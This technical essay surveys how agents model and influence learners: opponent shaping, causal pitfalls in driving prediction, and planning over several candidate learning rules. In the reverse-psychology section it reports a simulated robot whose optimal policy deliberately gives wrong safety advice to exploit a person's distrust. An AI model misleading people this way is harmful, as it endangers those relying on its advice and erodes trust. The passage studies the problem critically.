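L¹ = (x + y)² − 2x
L² = (x + y)² − 2y

The squared term penalises forces that don't cancel, and the other term rewards each rider for pedalling forwards. Two naive learners settle where x + y = 1, for example at x = y = 0.5, where both have zero loss.

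At that point, a LOLA rider with a learning rate of 0.1 predicts that the other rider will ease off by 0.2 for each extra unit of force she applies, so she pushes harder. If the other rider is a naive learner, her prediction is right. They settle into a pattern where he eases off by 0.025 at every step and she pushes 0.025 harder, and her loss keeps falling.

If he is also a LOLA rider, both push harder. Their total force settles at 1.33, and each loses 0.44 on average. At every step, each predicts that the other is about to ease off by 0.067, but neither ever does. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant". They prove that in this game, at any learning rate, LOLA can only settle on outcomes that are worse for both riders.

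One remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping, starts from LookAhead, an older method that predicts the other agent's next step but doesn't try to change it. LookAhead reliably converges, but its agents mostly defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Stable Opponent Shaping adds LOLA's attempt at influence to LookAhead, multiplied by a number p between 0 and 1. The algorithm lowers p when the attempt would push too far against LookAhead's direction or when the agents are close to settling. It matched LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma and always did better in the tandem game.

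In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when two LOLA agents each wrongly assume that the other is a naive learner. One fix is to have a second-order agent assume that the other is a LOLA agent, a third-order agent assume that the other is second-order, and so on. If this sequence converges, the agents at its limit are consistent, meaning that each predicts the other correctly. In the tandem game, with a learning rate of 0.1, the researchers' measure of inconsistency fell from 0.08 for LOLA to about 0.000002 at the sixth order. With a rate of 1, it rose from 128 to 131,072. COLA avoids the sequence by training neural networks to satisfy the consistency condition directly, and it brought the measure close to zero at every rate tested.

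Researchers had suspected that LOLA's wrong assumption caused its failures to settle on good outcomes. Willi and colleagues prove that consistent agents can fail in the same way. On the tandem at a rate of 0.1, one solution of their consistency equations has a total force of 1.17 and an average loss of 0.20. Compared with that solution, the wrong assumption accounts for a little over half of the LOLA riders' loss of 0.44. The other 0.20 remains even when each rider predicts the other correctly, because each knows that pushing will make the other push somewhat less.

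More recent methods try to avoid a fixed assumption about how the other agent learns. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) distinguishes methods that assume the other agent's learning algorithm from methods that treat its whole learning process as a game and practise playing it. The second kind needs no formula for how the other agent learns, but it still practises with particular learners. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) tested language-model agents in this way against opponents that started out more or less cooperative. The agents turned uncooperative faster when the opponent started out more cooperative. However, the researchers trained a separate agent for each opponent and tested it only against that opponent.

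*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* also suggests that some newer results are fragile. Its re-run of the Advantage Alignment method did not reproduce the published behaviour in any of three runs, under either of two payoff scales. Reciprocator succeeded in all eight runs with its released code, but in none of eight with the formula in its paper. COALA-PG exploited other agents as reported, but its recovery score in a mixed pool of agents was 0.035, against a target of 0.5. Errors in the re-run could explain some of these failures.

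### Mistaking correlation for influence on the road

A planner for an autonomous car can overrate its influence without any wrong assumption about learning, by misinterpreting recorded traffic. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) describes the question such a planner needs to answer: "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" The usual approach is to train a model that predicts the other driver's path given the car's own future path. But in the recordings, the driver in the car's position was also reacting to the other driver, and the model can mistake those reactions for influence.

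Suppose that in 100 recorded encounters at a roundabout, the driver already on it slows down 30 times, for reasons unrelated to the driver waiting to enter. She watches him and enters on 27 of the 30 occasions when he slows and on 7 of the 70 when he doesn't. A model trained on these recordings finds that when a car enters, the other driver slows 79% of the time (27 out of 34). But her entering didn't cause him to slow. If an autonomous car follows a fixed plan and enters whether or not he slows, he will slow only 30% of the time. A planner that uses this model therefore faces much the same choice as the agent that assumed 0.8 when the truth was 0.3.

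Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, use causal notation to express the difference. A conditional model estimates p(human path | robot path), the probability of the human's path given the robot's observed path. The planner needs p(human path | do(robot path)), where "do" means that the robot follows its path whatever the human does. Conditioning on the whole path amounts to assuming that the human knows the robot's plan in advance.

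Researchers demonstrated this error with two simulated cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human drives at 8 metres per second and the robot at 5, so the human would arrive first and has the right of way. The robot plans to accelerate hard to 10 metres per second. A conditional model, which predicts the human's behaviour given the robot's plan, predicted that the human would always yield and the cars would never collide. In 10,000 simulated runs of the plan, the human sometimes did not yield, and when he did, he braked much later than predicted. In the simulated traffic used to build the model, a robot car rarely accelerates like that unless the human is already slowing, so the model treats the acceleration as evidence that he is slowing.

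To look for the same fault in real data, Tang and colleagues tested Trajectron++, a leading prediction model, on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives. They split the car's next six seconds into three equal parts and measured how much each part improved the prediction of other cars' movements in the first two seconds. The car's later movements cannot cause what other cars did earlier, so the second and third parts should contribute nothing. For the error in final position, the three contributions were 0.033, 0.012 and 0.011, so each later part contributed about a third as much as the first. When the researchers blocked the input that carried information about the later parts, those contributions fell to zero.

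Standard accuracy tests would have favoured the faulty model. On one measure of fit, it beat a model with no information about the car's plans by 13.4%, while the corrected version's margin was only 4.8%. The faulty model fits the recordings better because they contain the correlation it exploits. On distance errors the two versions were nearly equal. Tang and colleagues tested neither version in a car, and they note that the harm would appear only in the small share of traffic situations where drivers interact closely.

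Some planners assume that any unexpected change in a person's behavior is a response to the agent. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) predicts what another driver would do if the autonomous car were absent and attributes any departure from that prediction to the car. The paper acknowledges that a real driver may be braking for someone three cars ahead, but describes the simplification as useful.

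*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) warns that conditioning predictions on the car's own plan can make a planner too aggressive, because the planner implicitly assumes others will yield. *INTERACT* (2026) reports that accurate prediction models have so far improved interactive planning only marginally. It attributes this partly to models that ignore the car's intentions, and adapts an existing step-by-step model to take them into account without retraining. Tang and colleagues similarly suggest predicting all the cars jointly and imposing the robot's planned path on the result. If the model receives at each step only the robot's movements so far, the predicted drivers cannot react to moves the robot has yet to make.

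A learning rule estimated from data can also overestimate influence. If teachers tend to reward pupils who are already starting to like a new method, a model fitted to classroom records will overestimate the effect of rewards.

### Advice for a person who is expected to do the opposite

In the tandem and roundabout examples, the agent expects people to yield more than they do. A robot can also count on a person's distrust when it plans. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a person and a robot searching 15 sites for threats. At each site, the robot scans first and advises the person whether to wear heavy protective gear. Going in without the gear is dangerous if there is a threat, and wearing it wastes time if there isn't.

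The person's trust is a number between 0 and 1, a/(a + b). Good advice adds 10 to a, and bad advice adds 20 to b. She follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to her trust. Guo and colleagues considered two ways she might act the rest of the time. A "disuse" person ignores the robot and relies on the threat estimate she received before the mission. A "reverse psychology" person does the opposite of what the robot says.

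If the robot assumes reverse psychology, distrust is as useful to it as trust. When her trust is 0.2, the robot can get her to wear the gear 80% of the time by advising her not to. Bad advice also changes her trust more than good advice does, which makes her response easier to predict. Starting from a = b = 100, where her trust is 0.5, one piece of good advice raises it to 0.524 and one piece of bad advice lowers it to 0.455. The robot could then predict her response 52.4% of the time after the good advice and 54.5% of the time after the bad advice. The optimal policy therefore gives deliberately wrong advice when trust is low, and even when it is slightly above 0.5.

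The table below shows the results when trust starts at 0.33 and the robot's sensors are accurate. Each entry is the average over 10,000 missions, and rewards are negative because they count harm and lost time.

| Robot assumes | Person's true behaviour | Mission reward | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse psychology | Reverse psychology | −768 | 0.22 |
| Reverse psychology | Disuse | −809 | 0.22 |
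| Disuse | Disuse | −711 | 0.48 |
| Disuse | Reverse psychology | −878 | 0.48 |

Treating a disuse person as a reverse-psychology person lowers the robot's reward by 98 points and cuts her final trust by more than half. Better sensors don't help. When the robot's scans were much less accurate, the same mismatched pair scored −803. Treating a reverse-psychology person as a disuse person lowers the reward by 110 points, so neither assumption is safe for reward, although only one of them leads the robot to mislead people. When trust started at 0.67, the wrong assumption lowered the reward by at most 21 points, because the two kinds of person behave alike when they trust the robot.

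To discourage the manipulation, Guo and colleagues gave the robot a bonus for accurate advice, which started at about 30 points and shrank almost to nothing by the last site. When the robot wrongly assumed that a disuse person used reverse psychology, the bonus raised the mission reward from −809 to −763 and the person's final trust from 0.22 to 0.35. When the person did use reverse psychology, the bonus lowered the reward from −768 to −833. The robot still gave misleading advice when only one site remained.

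The robot in these simulations knew exactly how trust changes (the learning rule) but had the wrong model of how trust leads to action (the choice rule). Mun and colleagues' 2026 lane-merging study tested the same kind of mismatch.

Guo and colleagues' robot also had no way to discover its mistake. After each site, it updated its estimate of her trust based on whether its advice had matched the threat, and ignored whether she had worn the gear.

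### What to log

Before each attempt to influence someone, the agent should record how likely it thinks she is to respond, and afterwards whether she did. Suppose Guo and colleagues' robot wants a person to wear the gear when her trust is 0.22 and the threat estimate is 50%. Expecting reverse psychology, it advises against the gear and predicts a 78% chance that she will wear it. A disuse person follows the bad advice 22% of the time and otherwise wears the gear half the time, so she wears it 39% of the time. A large gap between predicted and actual responses shows up quickly. If an agent predicts a response rate of 80% and the true rate is 30%, three responses in ten attempts favour the lower figure by about 340 to 1.

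The log also needs a baseline. At the roundabout, 30% of drivers slow down anyway, so an agent that counts them as successes will overrate its influence even if its record is accurate. It should log what people do in similar situations when it doesn't try to influence them, and preferably decide at random, in a few safe cases, whether to try. Some shortfall from the predicted results is normal even with a sound model, because the plan that looks best is often one whose effect the agent has overestimated. A shortfall that grows over time is more worrying. In Sagheb and colleagues' driving studies, people seemed to become harder to influence, so the predictions of a planner that assumed that drivers don't change would probably have become less accurate with each encounter.

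**Rising effort without the predicted response.** The LOLA riders push harder than naive learners and keep waiting for the other to ease off. A tutor can fall into a similar pattern. Suppose the earlier tutor, which mistakes a slow learner for a fast one, can measure her estimate exactly but never revises the rate it assumes. Its first four rewards fall short, so it plans three more. After those she is at 0.52, and it plans another three. It makes 12 plans in all, each time predicting that the next few rewards will be enough, before she reaches 0.9 after 22 rewards. No plan costs more than 0.20 for an expected gain of 1, so each looks worthwhile, but together they cost 1.10. The tutor could have spotted the problem after the first plan by logging the running total and comparing it with the original forecast.

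**Gains that appear only in the agent's own simulator.** The agent should record how much better it expects a steering plan to do than the safe one, and designers should measure the same difference in a simulator that the agent did not train or plan with. In the example at the start of this section, the agent's model predicts a gain of 3 from steering, but the actual result is a loss of 2. A second simulator helps only if its people behave differently from those in the agent's own. *Driving is a Game* (2025), whose planner both reacts to other drivers and tries to influence them, reports large improvements in interactive traffic but cautions that simulated drivers behave in only some of the ways real ones do. The assistive bandit showed that a robot can also draw over-confident conclusions just by watching, so designers should run the same check on an agent's estimates of what a person wants.

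## Planning with several possible learning rules at once

A tutor that plans only for fast learners wastes rewards on slow ones, but planning only for slow learners means it never helps the fast ones. An ensemble planner addresses this by planning with a set F of all the learning rules the designer finds plausible. Let J(π, f) be the expected result, after costs, when an agent with policy π deals with a learner who follows rule f. Each cell of a cross-test is a value of J, used to judge a finished policy. An ensemble planner uses these values to choose a policy.

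### Three objectives

A policy has a different J for each rule, so the planner needs a way to compare policies that do well with different learners. The simplest is the best average. The designer gives each rule a weight w(f), the probability that the learner follows it, and the planner solves

max over π of Σ w(f) J(π, f)

where the sum runs over all the rules in F. If the weights are right, no other policy of the same kind does better across a large number of learners. But a good average can include learners whom the policy leaves worse off than no help would.

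A designer who cannot accept that can ask for the best worst case:

max over π of [min over f in F of J(π, f)]

This objective needs no weights, and its guarantee holds whichever candidate is true. It suits cases where harm to one learner is hard to undo. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes RAMBO-RL, which treats such a problem as a two-player game. One player improves the policy, and the other adjusts the model of the world to make the policy fail, but only within a set of plausible models. Without that limit, the second player could always choose a model in which helping the learner does harm.

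The third option is a policy that uses a belief over the rules. The belief b starts at the designer's weights, and the agent updates it by Bayes' rule after each thing the learner does, just as it updates its belief about her internal state. The policy π(x, b) chooses each action from both the situation x and the belief b. The planner still maximises the average, but over a wider range of policies. Because a policy can ignore its belief, the best belief-based policy never has a lower average than the best policy without one. It can also choose an action that is worse in the short term because the learner's response will help distinguish the candidate rules. However, the planning problem gains one number for every candidate rule, so exact planning becomes impractical when there are many.

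The earlier tutor example shows how the objectives differ. Half of the tutor's pupils learn at a rate of 0.5 and half at 0.1. Each reward costs 0.05, success is worth 1, and the tutor can measure a pupil's estimate after any reward.

| Plan | Fast pupil | Slow pupil | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four rewards | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| 22 rewards | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
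| One reward, then measure | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.375 | −0.05 |

Of the three plans that fix the number of rewards in advance, four rewards has the best average and no rewards has the best worst case. Four rewards has a better average than none as long as more than one pupil in five is fast. The belief-based tutor gives one reward and looks at the result. A fast pupil is then at 0.5 and a slow one at 0.1, so the tutor gives the fast pupil three more rewards and stops with the slow one. Its average of 0.375 is close to the 0.40 of a tutor that knew each pupil's rate from the start. A strict worst-case planner would still give no rewards, because the first reward produces a net loss of 0.05 with a slow pupil.

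Few learners reveal their rule after one step. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021) computes the best and worst cases for how quickly a robot can infer which of two places in a living room a person is walking towards. The robot takes longest when the person zig-zags. An agent can be just as slow to identify a learner's rule, and until it does, a belief-based policy has little more information to use than a policy without a belief.

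### The choice on the assistive-bandit table

In the assistive-bandit cross-test, a designer can choose from six trained robots and a robot that copies the person's suggestions, which is the same as no help. The table below gives each robot's average and worst entry over the five learning rules, weighted equally, and then again without the Gittins learner. These values are calculated from the figures that Chan and colleagues published, not from a new experiment.

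| Robot trained for | Average, five rules | Worst case, five rules | Average without Gittins | Worst case without Gittins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.81 | −1.09 | 1.29 | 0.33 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.47 | −1.19 | 0.66 | −1.19 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.19 | −2.18 | 0.43 | −2.18 |
| Upper credible limit | −0.02 | −2.20 | 0.19 | −2.20 |
| Gittins index | −0.76 | −2.21 | −0.78 | −2.21 |
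| Already informed | −1.27 | −3.95 | −1.21 | −3.95 |
| None (copies her) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the best-average objective, the planner picks the robot trained for the epsilon-greedy learner. All six robots leave the Gittins learner, who needs help least, worse off, so a strict worst-case planner picks copying and helps no one. Choosing a robot at random doesn't change this, since any chance of using one of the six gives the Gittins learner an expected loss.

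If the designer has good reason to think that nobody follows the Gittins index, the epsilon-greedy robot's worst case rises to +0.33, and it is the best choice under both objectives. Under the average objective, it still beats copying if the probability of a Gittins learner is below 54% and the other four learners are equally likely.

A variant of the worst-case objective avoids giving her this veto. For each learner, it measures how far a robot falls short of the best available robot for that learner, and it picks the robot whose largest shortfall is smallest. The epsilon-greedy robot's largest shortfall is 2.81, with the win-stay-lose-shift learner. A robot that copies falls 3.75 short with the same learner, so this objective picks a robot that helps, even with the Gittins learner in the set.

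The average also depends on which learning rules the designer lists. If the designer drops the epsilon-greedy learner instead of the Gittins learner, the robot trained for Thompson sampling has the best average, at 0.79, and the epsilon-greedy robot falls to 0.49. Equal weights count every listed rule the same, however rare it is among real people, so they are not neutral.

If the robot knew each learner's rule and used the policy trained for it, the average gain would be 1.64, or 1.78 if it just copied the Gittins learner. Either gain is roughly double the 0.81 that the best single robot achieves. A robot that had to discover the rule during the 50 rounds would gain less, because it would make some choices before it knew the rule.

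A robot trained on a mixture of learning rules might beat every robot in the table. Chan and colleagues trained each network on one rule, but the same procedure could draw a learner with a different rule for each simulated game. Because the network has memory, it could learn to recognise the kind of learner from her suggestions and adapt, or copy her suggestions when she seems to need no help. With perfect training, its average would be at least 0.81, because it could always imitate the epsilon-greedy robot.

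### Paying learners whose speed is unknown

In *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024) tested a belief-based planner on a game called Stag Hunt. Two players each choose to hunt or to gather. If both hunt, each gets 5, and if both gather, each gets 2. If only one hunts, the hunter gets 0 and the other gets 4. When the other player hunts with probability p, hunting gives 5p on average and gathering gives 2 + 2p, so hunting is better only if p is above two thirds. Players who start out hunting less often than that tend to drift towards gathering, although both would do better if they both hunted.

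A mediator can add payments to either action. If p is 0.2, for example, a payment of more than 1.4 makes hunting the better choice. Once both players hunt often enough, the game's own rewards keep them hunting and the payments can stop. Huang and colleagues suggest subsidies for adopting a better but more expensive technology as a real case.

The simulated players learn by natural policy gradient. At each step, a player multiplies the probability of each action by exp(αA), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. A is the action's advantage, meaning how much higher its payoff is than that of the player's current mix of actions, and α is the learning rate. The learning rate varies randomly from step to step with a standard deviation of 0.3. Its mean is either 0.7 (slow) or 1.0 (fast), and the mediator does not know which.

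Huang and colleagues trained one payment strategy for slow learners, one for fast learners and one that used a belief over the two. They tested each from 25 starting points. The mediator has 500 steps and succeeds if the players' total payoff at the end is within 0.01 of the maximum of 10, so some failures may be near misses.

| Payment strategy | Success with slow learners | Cost with slow learners | Success with fast learners | Cost with fast learners |
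|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Tuned to fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Belief-based | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

Payments tuned to fast learners usually fail with slow learners. Payments tuned to slow learners still work on fast learners, but they cost 46% more than necessary. The belief-based strategy avoids most of that extra cost, though it misses the target with slow learners more often than the strategy tuned to them.

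Always assuming slow learners is the best choice if success matters much more than money. Averaged over the two kinds of learner, the belief-based strategy costs 1.1 less per run than always assuming slow learners, but succeeds 6.5 percentage points less often. It is therefore better only if a success is worth less than about 17, in the same units as the cost.

The failures with slow learners probably come from training rather than uncertainty about the rule. The belief-based mediator sees a sample of the players' learning rate at every step. The two possible means are one standard deviation apart, so after 16 of the 500 steps the chance that the evidence favours the wrong one is about 2%. Huang and colleagues report that training this strategy was unstable, and they kept the best version from training. A mediator dealing with real people would have to infer their learning rates from behaviour,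 so the experiment is an easy test of belief-based planning.

### What the average objective guarantees

Huang and colleagues' planner maximises the equally weighted average, over the candidate rules, of

β × (score of the final behaviour) − (total payments)

where β sets how much reaching the target matters relative to money. They prove that the policy with the best average is Pareto optimal. This means that no other policy does at least as well on both cost and distance from the target for every candidate rule, and better on at least one of these for some rule.

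Pareto optimality rules out wasteful policies but doesn't determine which of the remaining ones to choose. None of the three payment strategies in the table dominates another, since each has an advantage in cost or success with some learner. Even a mediator that never pays anything is Pareto optimal, because every other policy costs more.

The other guarantee concerns the worst case. The distance from the target cannot be negative, so if its average over n candidates is g, it is at most n × g for any one of them, or twice the average when there are two. So if β is large enough and some policy gets close to the target with every candidate, a planner that optimises the average also limits its distance from the target with each one. The guarantee weakens as the number of candidates grows. It also requires a very large β, at least 2 million for payments of up to 10, two players, 500 steps, two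 candidates and a tolerance of 0.01. The experiment used values between 20 and 70, so its good results are evidence of how the method works in practice and don't follow from the proof.

### When the true rule is not in the set

These guarantees all assume realisability, meaning that the true learning rule is one of the candidates. The belief update does not check this assumption. Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another, so the agent can become nearly certain of a rule that fits badly if the others fit worse.

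Suppose the players in the learning-rate experiment have a true mean rate of 0.5, slower than both candidates, 0.7 and 1.0. After ten typical observations, the evidence favours 0.7 over 1.0 by more than 100,000 to 1, compared with only about 150 to 1 if the true rate were 0.7. The mediator is therefore more confident in 0.7 when that rate is wrong than when it is correct, and it will choose payments too small for players who learn at 0.5.

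Comparing the observed rates with the 0.7 rule's prediction would catch this. Over 16 steps, the rates would average about 0.5, which is 2.7 standard errors below that prediction. An agent that plans with several rules should therefore test whether its favourite candidate predicts the learner well, not just better than the others. Many planners use disagreement between candidate models as a warning that they are extrapolating beyond their data, as *World Models* describes. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the candidates may share a mistake.

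If no candidate rule is exactly right but one is close, the resulting error is limited, though the available bound on it is loose. Huang and colleagues show that if the closest candidate differs from the true rule by at most d at each step, the final score can be off by at most T × d times the highest possible score. Here T is the number of steps, and the difference between two rules is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event. Over 500 steps with a d of 0.001, the bound is half the highest possible score. To bring it down to 5% of that score for every mean rate between 0.7 and 1.0, the designer would need about 2,000 candidates.

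Huang and colleagues advise using a larger set of possible learning rules when the designer knows less about the learners, and they suggest a neural network with adjustable parameters as a safe choice for complex rules. Exact belief-based planning is impractical with large sets, so for those they explore first and then plan with the best-fitting rule.

Sometimes a set of learning rules seems to lack the right rule because the state leaves out something the learner responds to. Huang and colleagues assume that a learner's next change depends only on her current behaviour and the current rewards. They argue that this suits people, who rely heavily on recent experience. They can also handle a learner who remembers the last few steps by adding those steps to the state. The simulated driver in Sagheb and colleagues' study, who reacts to how often the car has recently merged in front of him, could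 fit into such a set, but a driver who never forgets being pushed could not.

Another approach assumes a property that many learners share instead of listing possible learning rules. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) designs payments for very large populations without knowing the members' preferences or how their environment changes. It assumes only that they are no-regret learners, meaning roughly that their average regret shrinks towards zero. The total gap between their behaviour and the target then grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

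Assuming that people learn without regret covers many rules that a designer would not think to list, but it excludes some plausible ones. Win-stay-lose-shift learners and epsilon-greedy learners whose ε never falls keep making the same share of bad choices forever. Huang and colleagues also object that learning without regret usually requires carefully processing the whole history, which people with limited attention may not manage.

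In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) let the mediator learn the players' preferences from only the outcome of each round while steering them. The guarantees improve slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of rounds must grow 16-fold to halve the bound on the distance from the best outcome, and 256-fold to halve the bound on average payments.

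### Choosing the candidates

Each extra candidate learning rule makes planning harder, so the designer must decide which differences between learners matter most. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) compares two such differences. The learner in the paper is trying to sort animals into species and keeps a score for each possible sorting rule. When an example contradicts a rule, she multiplies its score by 1 − η, where η is her learning rate.

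Like the tutor, a teacher who assumes a rate of 0.5 when it is really 0.1 stops too early. After seven contradicting examples, the teacher expects a wrong rule to have less than 1% of its initial score, but it still has 48%. A mistake about the learner's starting point does much less harm because it enters the calculation only once, while a mistake about the rate compounds with every example. If the wrong rule's initial score is 20% higher than the teacher thinks, one more example at a rate of 0.5 makes up for it.

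Devidze and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the teacher's estimates of the initial scores are within 20% of the truth, the learner's final error is at most 1.5 times the target. But for any error in the teacher's estimate of the learning rate, however small, there are tasks where the learner ends up wrong at least half the time. So in their model, a set of candidates with different learning rates protects against more than a set with different initial scores.

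A school class is a real example of an ensemble, since one lesson has to serve everyone in it. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives both an average-case and a worst-case objective for a teacher who prepares one set of examples for students with different learning algorithms. In *Iterative Classroom Teaching*, Yeo, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2018) prove that a teacher who knows how each student learns can bring a whole class to the target even if the students start in different places and learn at different speeds. Their bound on the number of examples needed grows with the number of students or the number of task dimensions, whichever is smaller, so once there are as many students as dimensions, adding more students doesn't raise it. They also show that their method tolerates some error in what the teacher knows about the students.

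Sometimes the teacher can find one action that works for all the possible learners, and so doesn't have to choose between them. Zhu and colleagues discuss a student who estimates the slope of a line from one example (x, y). An ordinary student takes y/x. A cautious student shrinks her estimate towards zero, to xy/(x² + λ), where λ measures her caution. If the true slope is 2 and the example is (1, 2), the ordinary student learns 2, and a student with λ = 1 learns only 1. The teacher could correct for this by showing the cautious student the false example (1, 4), but that would teach the ordinary student a slope of 4. With the true example (10, 20), the ordinary student learns 2 and the cautious student learns 1.98. Zhu and colleagues note that if the teacher doesn't know λ, no finite set of examples is certain to teach the slope exactly, but a well-chosen set can make the error negligible.

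The same idea applies to spaced review, where a program decides when a person should next practise a word or fact. According to *DAS3H* (2019), a common method is to review the item whose estimated memory strength is closest to a fixed threshold, and Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer found that in many situations this is only slightly less efficient than an exhaustive search for the best schedule.

Suppose two memory models both predict a 90% chance of recall after one day. In one, the chance falls by a tenth of its current value each day, and in the other it falls as (1 + t)^−0.152, where t is the time in days. If a review is due when the chance reaches 80%, it comes after 2.1 days under the first model and 3.3 under the second. With a threshold of 50%, it comes after 6.6 days under the first and about 95 under the second. When it's unclear which model is right, the higher threshold is much safer,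 although it requires more reviews.

Researchers on spaced review can choose from several memory models, and *Interpretable Memory Models for Spaced Repetition* (2026) argues that accuracy on held-out data cannot distinguish between them. That is a good reason to plan with more than one model. But the simulators for testing schedules are themselves built on memory models, and the paper finds no randomised comparisons between the leading algorithms on real users. In other kinds of teaching, *RLTutor* (2021) describes work from 2016 that used several modelled students to plan lessons for real students.

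Robots can also hold several models of a person to save computation. Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning*, gave a simulated car three models of a driver. One assumes he will keep doing what he was doing, another assumes he acts optimally but ignores the car, and the most complex assumes the car can influence him. The car switches to a more complex model when the expected improvement justifies the extra computation. It performed about as well as a car that always used the best model, with far less computation. These three models would not protect the car if none of them described the driver.

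*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (2024) tested a robot with people who behaved in ways its model didn't cover. The robot reaches for objects on a table it shares with a person, and moves in ways that lead the person to pick a different object. Over 1,000 simulated trials, it coped fairly well with a stubborn person who never changed goals. It did worse with an adversarial person who always went for whichever object the robot seemed to be going for, the opposite of the response it had learned to expect.

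## Working out the learning rule during the interaction

An agent that holds several candidate learning rules doesn't have to keep planning for all of them. The learner's responses are evidence about which rule she follows, so the agent can look for the one that fits and then plan for it alone. Online model selection does this in four steps:

1. Give each candidate rule a starting probability.
2. Put the learner in a situation where the candidates predict different responses.
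3. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule after she responds.
4. Repeat until one candidate is well ahead, and plan with it.

The tutor that gave one reward and then measured the pupil's estimate followed these steps, and it needed only one response to identify how the pupil learns. Most learners take longer to identify, and how much longer depends largely on the situations the agent chooses.

### Telling two rules apart

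Suppose a tutoring program assigns equal probability to two rules for how a pupil chooses among four methods: win-stay-lose-shift, and epsilon-greedy with an ε of 0.1. Her favourite method has worked 8 times out of 9, and none of the others has worked more than half the time, but the favourite fails on her next try.

Under the definitions that Chan and colleagues use, a win-stay-lose-shift pupil always abandons a method that has just failed. An epsilon-greedy pupil usually keeps it here, because its record of 8 out of 10 is still the best. She picks it deliberately 90% of the time and by chance in a quarter of the remaining cases, so she stays with probability 0.925 and switches with probability 0.075. A switch therefore favours win-stay-lose-shift by about 13 to 1 and raises its probability from 50% to 93%. A second switch in the same circumstances raises it to 99.4%. A pupil who stays even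 once after a failure cannot be following win-stay-lose-shift.

The program learns almost nothing from a success. The win-stay-lose-shift pupil is certain to stay, and the epsilon-greedy pupil stays 92.5% of the time, so seeing her stay raises the probability of win-stay-lose-shift only from 50% to 52%. The program would need to see about 60 stays in a row to reach 99%.

This test works only if the agent sees the payoffs. The robot in the assistive bandit does not, so it can't tell whether the person stayed after a success or after a failure.

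Ruling out a candidate rule after one response is also risky, because people make mistakes. If the designer assumes that a win-stay-lose-shift pupil stays by mistake after 5% of failures, one stay after a failure favours epsilon-greedy by about 18 to 1 but doesn't rule out win-stay-lose-shift.

### Choosing informative probes

A probe is an action that the agent takes partly to see how the learner responds. Statisticians rate a probe by its expected information gain, which is the mutual information between the response and the quantity they want to know:

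U(d) = average of log [p(v | y, d) / p(v)]

Here d is the probe, y is the response and v is the identity of the true rule. The gain is large when the response is likely to change the probabilities a lot. With two equally likely candidates, it can be at most 1 bit. In the pupil's case, a failure of her favourite method gives 0.80 bits and a success gives 0.04 bits. A failure that puts a different method in the lead gives 0.34 bits, because an epsilon-greedy pupil usually switches to the new leader, while a win-stay-lose-shift pupil switches at random.

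*Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning* (Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues, 2023) used this measure to design bandit experiments with people. The three candidate models were looser versions of the usual strategies. In the first, the person repeats a rewarded choice and otherwise uses Thompson sampling. In the second, the person follows an epsilon-greedy strategy with a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. In the third, the person moves between a hidden exploring state and a hidden exploiting state, depending partly on recent rewards. The exact probability of a sequence of choices is too hard to compute for these models, so the researchers simulated data from them and trained a neural network to estimate the information gain. The same network could then quickly turn a real participant's choices into probabilities for the three models.

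*Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Simulator Models of Cognition* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers optimised the payoff probabilities of three options. Each participant made 30 choices in each of five blocks. The researchers used the first two blocks to find the best model for that participant and the other three to estimate the model's parameters. The optimised probabilities identified the best model for each person more efficiently than probabilities drawn as in an earlier study of 451 people. The paper reports that the best probabilities for this purpose are extreme ones, which experimenters almost never use. An agent that relies on ordinary situations to reveal a person's learning rule may therefore wait a long time.

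### How many steps identification takes

Huang and colleagues define when an agent can identify the rule at all. A set F of candidate rules is identifiable in T steps, with error probability δ, if there is some way of choosing payments such that, whichever candidate is true, it is also the one that best explains the responses after T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. In symbols:

max over strategies ψ of [min over f in F of P(f_MLE = f)] ≥ 1 − δ

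The maximum-likelihood estimate, f_MLE, is the candidate rule that gives the highest probability to everything the learner did. The definition assumes realisability, meaning that the learner's true rule is in the candidate set, because the estimate can only be one of the candidates.

They also bound the number of steps. The bound uses the squared Hellinger distance between two predictions, which is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. Suppose that in every state the agent has some payment for which any two candidates' predictions are at least ζ apart on this measure. Then the number of steps it needs is of the order of

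(1/ζ) × log(|F|/δ)

where |F| is the number of candidates. The proof gives a constant of 4.

For the pupil, ζ is 0.73 after a failure of her favourite method and 0.04 after a success. With an error probability of 1%, the bound is 31 failures or 556 successes. Two failures or 60 successes are actually enough, so the bound is far too high, but it correctly shows that successes give much weaker evidence than failures.

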